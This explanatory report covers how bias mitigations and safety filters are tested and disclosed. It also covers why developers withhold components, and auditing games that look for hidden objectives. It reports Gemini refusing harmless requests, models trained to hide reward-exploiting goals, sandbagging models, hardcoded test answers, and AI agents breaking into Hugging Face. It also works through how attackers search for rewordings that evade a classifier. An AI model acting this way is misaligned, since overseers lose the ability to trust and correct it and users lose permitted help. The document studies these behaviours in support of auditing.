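### How rewriting and retraining can give the same average

The firefighters show why the location of a mitigation matters. Suppose a model draws women for 5% of "firefighter" prompts, and the developer adds "woman" to half of them. If the word always works, the share of women becomes

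$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.525$$

or 52.5%. If the word works only 90% of the time and the model otherwise follows its old habit, the share is 47.75%.

Retraining the model on more pictures of women firefighters could also produce 52.5%. Someone who requested 1,000 firefighters would count about 525 women with either method, but other prompts could give very different results. In this invented comparison, the rewriter adds "woman" to half of all prompts that name a job, and the model originally drew women 5% of the time for every prompt:

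| Prompt | With the rewriter | With the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A firefighter | 52.5% women | 52.5% women |
| A person hosing down a burning house | 5%, because the prompt names no job | Perhaps close to 52.5% |
| A lumberjack | 52.5% | Perhaps still 5%, because the new pictures showed only firefighters |
| A firefighter holding a sign that says | "Woman" on up to half the signs | No added word |
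| A London firefighter in 1900 | 52.5%, which is historically wrong | Lower, if the model has learned what old photographs look like |

A test that included only the first prompt would find no difference. Requesting four pictures at a time might reveal one. If the rewriter adds its word once per request, all four pictures show women in half of the requests. A retrained model that draws each picture independently gives four women in only 7.6% of requests ($0.525^4$). A result of 7.6% would not rule out a rewriter, because one that treats each picture separately gives the same rate.

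Rewriting can also hide the model's own bias completely. If the developer adds "woman" to half of the prompts and "man" to the other half, and both words always work, half of the pictures show women, whether the model would otherwise have drawn women 5% or 95% of the time. This matters when the developer changes the model. DALL-E 3 tended to draw women by default, so a rule that added only "woman", written for a model that drew mostly men, would have made its pictures less balanced.

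### Google's Gemini images

Google's chatbot Gemini is a public example of how bias mitigation can go wrong when it ignores context. In February 2024, Google added a feature that generated images of people. According to MobileSyrup (2024), requests for Nazi-era German soldiers produced a racially diverse group, and images of the Founding Fathers of the United States included people who weren't white. Gizmodo (2024) also reports images of Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people.

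Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people three weeks after launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, gave two causes for the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless requests.

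The diverse soldiers resemble the last row of the firefighter table, so a prompt rewriter is a plausible cause, but post-training that rewarded variety on every prompt could have produced the same pictures. Raghavan used the word "tuning" without saying whether Google had changed the weights of Imagen 2 (the image model behind the feature), the weights of the chat model, or the instructions for rewriting prompts. Editing the instructions can take minutes, whereas changing either model's weights takes another round of training.

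Raghavan's second cause, that Gemini became more cautious over time, is also incomplete. A model's weights don't change by themselves, so if this happened after launch, Google must have changed the model or another part of the system. If it happened during development, his explanation leaves open why testing missed it. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on, but Raghavan gave no failure rate for the old version.

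People noticed this failure quickly because a single picture showed it. A generator that draws nearly every firefighter as a man may take much longer to attract complaints, since each picture is plausible and the bias appears only when somebody counts the men and women across many pictures. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore hear more about overcorrection than about the original bias.

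### Dialect prejudice that survived human feedback

Similarly, a mitigation in a language model may work on the prompts people usually test and fail on others. The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which tested 12 models. The newest was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

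The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

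For a trait $x$ and $n$ pairs of tweets, the comparison comes down to an average:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{AAE version of tweet } i)}{P(x\mid \text{standard version of tweet } i)}$$

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the trait more with AAE.

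To see what human feedback changed, the team compared GPT-3, trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5, trained with it. They took the traits that each model associated most strongly with African Americans and rated them from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit mention of race | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

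The results in the first row improved greatly, but the change in the second could have been due to chance. A developer that tested for racism only by naming racial groups would have concluded that post-training had largely fixed the problem.

The team also gave models hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted speakers of AAE in 68.7% of cases and speakers of Standard American English in 62.1%. Courts don't decide cases this way, but employers do use language models to screen applicants, and an applicant's writing can reveal their dialect.

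GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training two open models themselves, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on human preference data that included Anthropic's public comparisons. They tried three training methods on Llama. The overall pattern of dialect associations hardly changed, even when they translated the training data into African American English.

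Their results differ from those of Hofmann and colleagues in other respects. Llama 3 associated both very bad and very good traits with AAE, and neutral ones with Standard American English. When prompts explicitly mentioned race, the traits the models linked most strongly to African Americans were unfavorable on average. The finding that preference training leaves dialect prejudice largely intact therefore looks better supported than the finding that models speak well of African Americans when a prompt mentions race.

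More recent studies have found the prejudice in newer models. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open-weight models on housing decisions and added two Nigerian varieties of English. All ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative traits than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English when the speaker was a prospective tenant, but worse when the speaker was a prospective neighbor or roommate. The results for the Nigerian varieties are less certain than those for AAE because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

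In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the original pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The bias against AAE was larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately. This matters for hiring because a recruiter may well ask a model to rank applicants against each other. Tests on other Llama models didn't consistently show the same increase.

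Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the gains did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons. A developer could therefore report a real improvement from one kind of test, while a customer who used the model for ranking might never see it.

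Naming the dialect made the bias worse in this study, whereas naming race had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sound more favorable, perhaps because the two are different cues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also found a difference between stating an identity and revealing it through language. Two open models refused more requests from users who said they were Black. When the instruction was in AAE, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers contained more negative content on sensitive topics. The paper concluded that safety training relies too heavily on explicit keywords. It also cites evidence that reward models tend to score AAE lower, which would reinforce the prejudice during post-training.

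Most of this evidence comes from open models, partly because the method Hofmann and colleagues used requires the probability of particular words. Restrictions on OpenAI's programming interface forced them to modify some of their experiments on GPT-4. They also observed that common datasets for human-feedback training contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The developer of a closed model may have added such examples since then, but unless it publishes this, outsiders can only guess by testing the finished product.

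### What the political-bias tests measure

Political bias is harder to test because people disagree about what a fair answer looks like. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford business school study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how language models discuss contentious topics. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias. US procurement rules now address bias disclosure, as a later section explains.

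OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

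OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than earlier ones. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers concerned politics, up to 1% of those could have been biased.

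Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests taking opposite sides of an issue, such as one essay for each party's healthcare policy. The main score, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which the model helps both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic called the differences among the top four very small.

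The two companies measure different things. A model that wrote equally inflammatory essays for both parties could do well on Anthropic's main score but would probably get a lower score from OpenAI's grader for amplifying the users' views. Neither score measures political bias in general, and Anthropic acknowledged that other measures might give quite different results.

They also published different amounts:

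| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Examples from two topics | Full set available to download |
| Instructions to the grader | A simplified outline | Full text |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks by Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| Changes to training | None described | Examples of traits that Anthropic rewards |

Anyone can repeat Anthropic's test, including on newer models, but outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's. OpenAI's definitions are still clear enough for outsiders to base a similar test on them.

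Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked for favoritism and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. This makes it unlikely that Claude's grades simply reflected favoritism toward itself. But models that learned from similar text could share a political slant and miss the same faults, so the agreement doesn't show that the graders are neutral.

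OpenAI reported the 30% improvement without saying what had caused it. The company may have changed the training data, the reward or the system prompt, or the new models may have improved for unrelated reasons. OpenAI wrote that it had built the evaluation to "test and train" its models. If the grader, or one like it, also supplied part of the reward, GPT-5 may partly have learned to produce answers that the grader scores well. The evaluation would then have the same weakness as the user trials before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI did not say whether it had kept the grader separate from the reward. OpenAI has also described feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, which could in principle provide a check that doesn't depend on a model.

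Anthropic disclosed more about its methods. It uses *character training*, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that better match a set of written traits. It published seven of these traits, including one about answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. It did not say how much weight the traits have in the reward, or how the scores would change without them.

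Readers can't answer that question from the published scores, because Anthropic tested Claude with its website's system prompt, which asks for even-handed behavior, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic found that a system prompt can make a substantial difference. Outsiders can measure the prompt's effect, since the prompt and the test are public and programmers can run Claude with their own instructions. To measure the effect of character training, they would need a copy of Claude from before that training, which only Anthropic has.

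## Why developers keep these components secret

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for leaving the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the construction of the dataset and the training method out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

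Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, which The Verge published the next day, quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" but would become one as models grew more powerful. He repeated the point a month later in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), where he said the field was still in "the competitive phase".

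Neither reason fits everything OpenAI withheld. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index that scores developers on transparency, gave GPT-4 a zero for not disclosing the size of its training data, quoting the 2023 statement as the basis. A figure rounded to one significant digit would have met the index's requirement. Such a figure seems unlikely to have helped an attacker, and OpenAI has since published a rough size for GPT-6 Astra's training data under the EU's AI Act.

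Developers still give the same two reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The safety reason is stronger than it was in 2023. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the harm Sutskever expected from more capable models is no longer hypothetical. But a dangerous model can have parts that are harmless to describe, and the case for secrecy differs a lot between a reward pipeline, a vulnerability filter and a prompt rewriter.

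### Competition and copying

Sutskever told The Verge that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build, and that many companies wanted to do the same. A published recipe would spare them both the failed and the successful experiments. Amazon's Rufus-Air team built its pipeline from public components, which shows how much work a competitor could save. The owners of those components chose to share them, but a company that had paid to develop its own would have good reason to keep them secret.

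Anthropic also makes a safety argument for keeping its methods from competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 analyzing Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

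McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a technique that speeds up research, but outsiders can't separate it from the commercial argument, because publishing the same details would both help a competitor and accelerate the industry. Both arguments are much weaker for test results. If GitHub published the share of SQL injections that Copilot's filter stops, competitors would learn how good the filter was without learning how to build one. GitHub might lose some customers if the figure were low, but they would have a good reason to leave.

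An assessor with the full text can check whether the stated reason for a redaction is accurate. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The public version had five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to "intellectual property protection". METR judged that reason appropriate for all four, although one of the passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Readers of the public version could not have found this minor discrepancy.

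### Secrets that fit in a sentence

People who plan outside inspections of training runs distinguish between *diffuse* information, such as training data, which is valuable only in bulk, and *concentrated* information, such as a model's design or a detail of its training algorithm, which fits in a few sentences.

The two need different protection. Anthropic's public set of human preferences from 2022 has about 160,000 comparisons. If it were secret, an assessor who memorized 100 of them would leave with 0.06% of the set, too little to help train a competing model. A developer can therefore let assessors analyze such data on its own computers and limit how much they copy out.

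Limits on downloads don't protect information that can be stated briefly. The Rufus-Air team found that omitting one division from the reward calculation improved its search agent. An engineer could take that finding to another company in a single sentence, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement and the engineer's honesty.

A secret can also be short and worth very little. Fernhill, the invented company from earlier sections, blocks code that its filter scores above 0.7. A competitor's filter would score the same code differently, so Fernhill's threshold would be useless to the competitor. The same is true of the weights in a reward, which depend on the graders they combine. The table applies the distinction to the components in this reference. Its last two columns are judgments, not measurements.

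| Component | Kind of information | Value to a competitor | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | Diffuse | High in bulk | Low |
| Instructions to annotators | Partly concentrated | Moderate | Moderate if they cover refusals |
| Weights that combine the graders | Concentrated | Low without the same graders | Low |
| A filter's threshold | Concentrated | Low | Low without the scores |
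| The filter model itself | Diffuse | Moderate | High if users want to get past it |
| Instructions for rewriting prompts | Concentrated | Low | Low, unless they also enforce a safety rule |
| Error rates | Concentrated | Low, except in advertising | Low to moderate |

Instructions for rewriting prompts are hard to keep secret. With DALL-E 2, words added to users' prompts appeared on signs in the pictures. A developer that withholds the instructions protects very little from competitors, while users lose an explanation of why their pictures look as they do.

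### Attackers and known designs

Someone who knows how a filter works may be able to write an input that gets past it. Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed a similar problem in cryptography in 1883, when he argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. Only the key has to be secret, and its owner can replace it easily. Publishing the rest lets experts look for mistakes before an enemy exploits them.

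Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument against hiding gaps in a filter's coverage. Fernhill's filter reads only Python and JavaScript. Keeping that secret works only if nobody tries PHP, and a curious programmer could find the gap in an afternoon.

The principle doesn't fully apply to a learned classifier, which has no key. Its behavior depends on a very large number of weights, and it makes mistakes that its developer can't list in advance. An attacker with a copy can search for those mistakes automatically. The developer then has to retrain the classifier, and the new version will have its own mistakes.

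Suppose a classifier stops 99% of requests for dangerous instructions, and each rewording has an independent chance $q$ of 1% of getting through. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker with a private copy of the component can make 300 attempts unseen and have a 95% chance of finding a wording that works. If the attacker has to use the real product, and the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance is 4.9% per account. Reaching 95% would take about 60 accounts, which the developer might notice. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, which makes a private copy even more useful.

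Publishing the fact that a classifier stops 99% of requests would barely change an attacker's chances. A breakdown of the error rate is more sensitive than the overall figure, since it could show an attacker where to start. The developer needs to protect the classifier's weights and prevent unlimited access to its scores.

How much secrecy matters depends on whether anyone wants to defeat the component. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon wants to get past the classifier that blocks it, but a programmer using Copilot usually doesn't want code with an SQL injection flaw. An attacker might want that programmer to get flawed code, however. Copilot tends to imitate the code around it, so an attacker who knew which flaws its filter missed could add an unsafe file to a shared project to induce them, or look for them in software written with Copilot. But the same attacker could already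 find such flaws by asking Copilot for a thousand database functions and scanning the results. Meta already lets anyone run its code filter, CodeShield, and publishes the filter's error rates.

The security argument is even weaker for most bias mitigation. A user who wants a picture of a male firefighter can ask for one, so there is no restriction to bypass.

Charnock and colleagues warn that giving even evaluators access to safety classifiers creates some risk, because evaluators could learn about weaknesses, and leaks of that information would help attackers. They think developers can probably manage this risk with precautions common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and escorts for visitors.

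### Annotators, users and data vendors

Privacy is a good reason to withhold some preference data. OpenAI trained InstructGPT largely on prompts from customers, and conversations with a chatbot can contain medical or financial details. Removing annotators' names may not protect their privacy either. Only about ten of the 40 or so contractors for InstructGPT were 35 or older, so a published record that gave each person's age group, sex and nationality could let a former colleague identify who had made which judgments.

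Records that link votes to individuals are also the ones needed to tell whether annotators were undecided or split into opposing groups. An assessor could protect annotators' privacy by examining those records inside the company and publishing only how much the annotators disagreed. Privacy is no reason to withhold the instructions that annotators received, and OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT.

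Contracts are another obstacle, since data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from releasing what they buy. Such terms can keep a developer from publishing a dataset it already has, but they are a weaker excuse for withholding future purchases, because a large customer can ask for different terms.

Withholding information about vendors can also hide safety problems. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to Claude through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Between May 2025 and April 2026 they generated around 133 million exchanges, and the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of them. Outside vendors had screened these people. Anthropic later acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even attackers in "CB-1", the lower of its categories for chemical and biological threats. The public learned this from Anthropic's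 risk report. Announcing the gap while it was open would have invited misuse, but Anthropic could have told an assessor how its vendors screened people without identifying any annotators.

### Lawsuits and political attacks

OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention fear of lawsuits in the statements above, so its role is an inference. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training data, some observers suspected that it wanted to avoid copyright claims. Sutskever told Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

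A safety test can create a similar problem. If Fernhill publishes that its filter misses one flaw in five, a customer who suffers a break-in can quote the figure in court. Developers have reason to consider this legal risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control".

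However, secrecy gives limited protection because courts can order companies to hand over internal test results. Publishing an error rate may help a developer, since it warns customers about the risk. GitHub tells Copilot's users to review every suggestion, and they could judge how carefully to do so if they knew how often the filter misses vulnerable code.

Political attacks are a more specific worry for bias mitigation, because the developer has to choose what counts as fair. Critics could quote an instruction to add "Black" to some image prompts. Hostility from officials can be serious. MINT Research (2026) summarizes a US court ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the government. The ruling quotes President Trump calling the company "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE", and the judge concluded that officials had set out to make a public example of it.

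Nothing in that summary suggests that Anthropic's published values provoked the attack, so it is weak evidence that disclosure is dangerous. By the end of the case, the government's remaining concern was that a future model update might contain hidden vulnerabilities, and a company can answer that accusation more easily if outsiders can inspect its updates. Secrecy didn't protect Google either. People objected to the pictures Gemini produced without needing to see its instructions, and Google then had to explain its intentions in the middle of a scandal.

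### Pipelines that change constantly

A full description of a reward pipeline takes work to write and soon goes out of date. OpenAI's updates often combine many small changes, so after engineers and lawyers spent a month checking a document, the pipeline it described might no longer exist. Outside assessments also take staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may lack staff with experience in setting up secure access, and that any staff who have this experience may be too busy.

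Documenting every change to a reward pipeline would be a big job, judging by how hard it was to assemble the records of one serious incident, the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating it but needed six days over three visits, according to Reuters. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

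But developers need records of changes to these components for their own safety work. Anthropic believed it had removed almost all the leaks of reasoning to its graders and then found more. A reliable log of changes to its graders might have shortened the search. Measuring a component also takes much less work than describing it. Fernhill could rerun its test of 2,000 suggestions whenever it changed the filter, then publish the new error rates with a version number. This is more useful when the filter changes often, since a test of last year's version may no longer apply.

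### What an assessor may see, and what it may publish

Most of these are reasons against publishing to everyone, and they are much weaker when a developer discloses only to one assessor under contract. Private conversations and classifier weights can stay on the developer's computers. Competition remains a concern for information compact enough to remember, such as a training method, because the assessor can't forget it. Developers may also still fear lawsuits, since the assessor's findings could end up in court, and their staff may even have more work.

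In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to competitors. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both precautions make sense where proprietary information is concentrated. Control over a report's text goes much further, because the companies could also use it to suppress embarrassing findings.

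The two people said that on October 5 the companies were still seeking strict control. By October 8, one of the two people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters had seen an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

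Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the third, which has similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

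Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. It also reports that one of them, Apollo Research, says OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

These terms do more to protect an assessor's conclusions than to help the public check them. METR's November report on Anthropic's pace of development came from a separate arrangement. METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but readers still could not see most of the best evidence, and METR said the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal.

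Assessors may also hold back without being told to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power, in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said that when drafting and redacting the report, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents.

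A government assessor doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill in the same way, but it can have its own reasons not to publish. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, to pause its public reports while the administration implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes the Journal's account to unnamed sources. If the account is right, developers could show their models to the government without the public learning the test results.

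## What outside researchers cannot establish

Using only prompts and answers, outside researchers have measured how often Copilot suggests vulnerable code and shown that people's dialect affects models' judgments of them. But tests of a finished product leave open which component caused a behavior, whether a safeguard worked or was never needed, and whose judgments the developer trained into the model. They also leave open whether the result holds for other inputs, whether a later version behaves the same way, and whether anyone can repeat the test.

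### What a test of the finished product leaves open

Engineers normally trace a fault by examining a system's parts separately. Casper and colleagues point out in their paper on audits that an auditor with only black-box access can't do this, because they can't separate the filters from the model. That is why the two invented coding assistants from the section on filters looked equally safe to users. Asking the model doesn't help either, because the reasons a language model gives for its decisions tend not to match how it reached them.

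Outside testers also have difficulty telling whether a clean test result is due to a safeguard. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests to Fernhill's coding assistant and gets only secure code back. The filter may have removed some insecure answers, or the model may not have written any. If the model writes insecure code for 1 request in 100, the chance that it writes none in 200 is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. If it does so for 1 request in 1,000, the chance is 82%, so the assistant would usually pass even if the filter did nothing. Fernhill's customers are safe in both cases until the company switches to a model that writes insecure code more often and starts to depend on the filter.

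More tests give a tighter limit on the failure rate, but only for requests of the same kind. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true rate for such requests is probably below 0.1%, since at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. But 3,000 prompts that name a person's race might not reveal prejudice against a dialect. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

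Results also go out of date. A tester needs about 2,200 answers from each version of a product to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 7%, and has to collect the old version's answers before the developer withdraws it. If a second team later gets a different result, the first team may have made a mistake, or the product may have changed. Charnock and colleagues say that independent replication depends on evaluators keeping access to the same model after newer ones replace it. Such access also makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

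If a chatbot gives very cautious medical advice, outside researchers cannot tell from the advice alone whether the developer told annotators to prefer caution, the annotators preferred it themselves, or the tendency came from pre-training. Casper and colleagues note that knowing the annotators were unrepresentative suggests to an auditor which social biases to look for. Outsiders who don't know who the annotators were cannot narrow their search this way.

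### Anthropic's auditing game

Researchers can test how much access helps by playing *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model with a known fault and another tries to find the fault without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's best-known game. The researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, then to conceal that objective. The game therefore tested whether auditors could uncover the kind of fault that a flawed reward pipeline might produce by accident.

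*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. This shows that auditors can succeed, but four teams are too few to show which kinds of access determined whether a team succeeded. Auditors vary in skill, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can restart the same game from scratch any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools to look for recognizable concepts in its internal calculations. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which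 raised the success rate to 42%.

Interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data were key to winning. In one example, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed. Users of a closed model have neither interpretability tools nor access to the training data, so with only a chat window they have to guess what to look for.

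Anthropic gave two other agents different tasks. One built a test for a behavior from a description of it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The other agent held hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had implanted. But a person then had to read the many transcripts it flagged. The three agents faced different models and tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, though they do suggest that testing for a suspected fault is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

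Anthropic improved its investigator agent on the same game it used for the final measurement, so the agent may do worse elsewhere. Researchers had implanted the faults, and naturally occurring ones may look different. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so a tool that helped an agent might not help a human auditor. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the game's model, so outsiders can study a similar model.

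### Later games with different tools

The March 2025 game had only one hidden objective. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as agreeing with users who were wrong or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained every version not to admit its behavior. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

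| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that starts the model's replies in many different ways | 51.6% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity, meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

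Only the last of these tools requires access to the model's internals, and it did worst. Other white-box tools helped with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had taught the behavior through written descriptions and used the weaker of two methods to train against confession. With the stronger method, white-box tools slightly lowered the average success rate.

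The "black-box" tools in these tests had more access than most outsiders do, so the results count less against Casper and colleagues than they seem to. The three best tools relied on starting the model's reply for it or removing the chat format, which users of a chat website can't do. AuditBench also included no tool for searching training data, a method Anthropic had found very useful in the earlier game.

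The agent also failed to follow up on some good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might have made the connection, so AuditBench may understate the value of white-box access. However, every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't account for false alarms.

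In one of the 14 behaviors, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. When a helper got the model to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. An outsider who never thought to claim a job at Anthropic could test such a model at length without finding the fault.

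Among models trained on examples of the behavior and given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best represents future frontier models.

False alarms were a serious problem in an auditing game led by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They identified one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three harmless ones.

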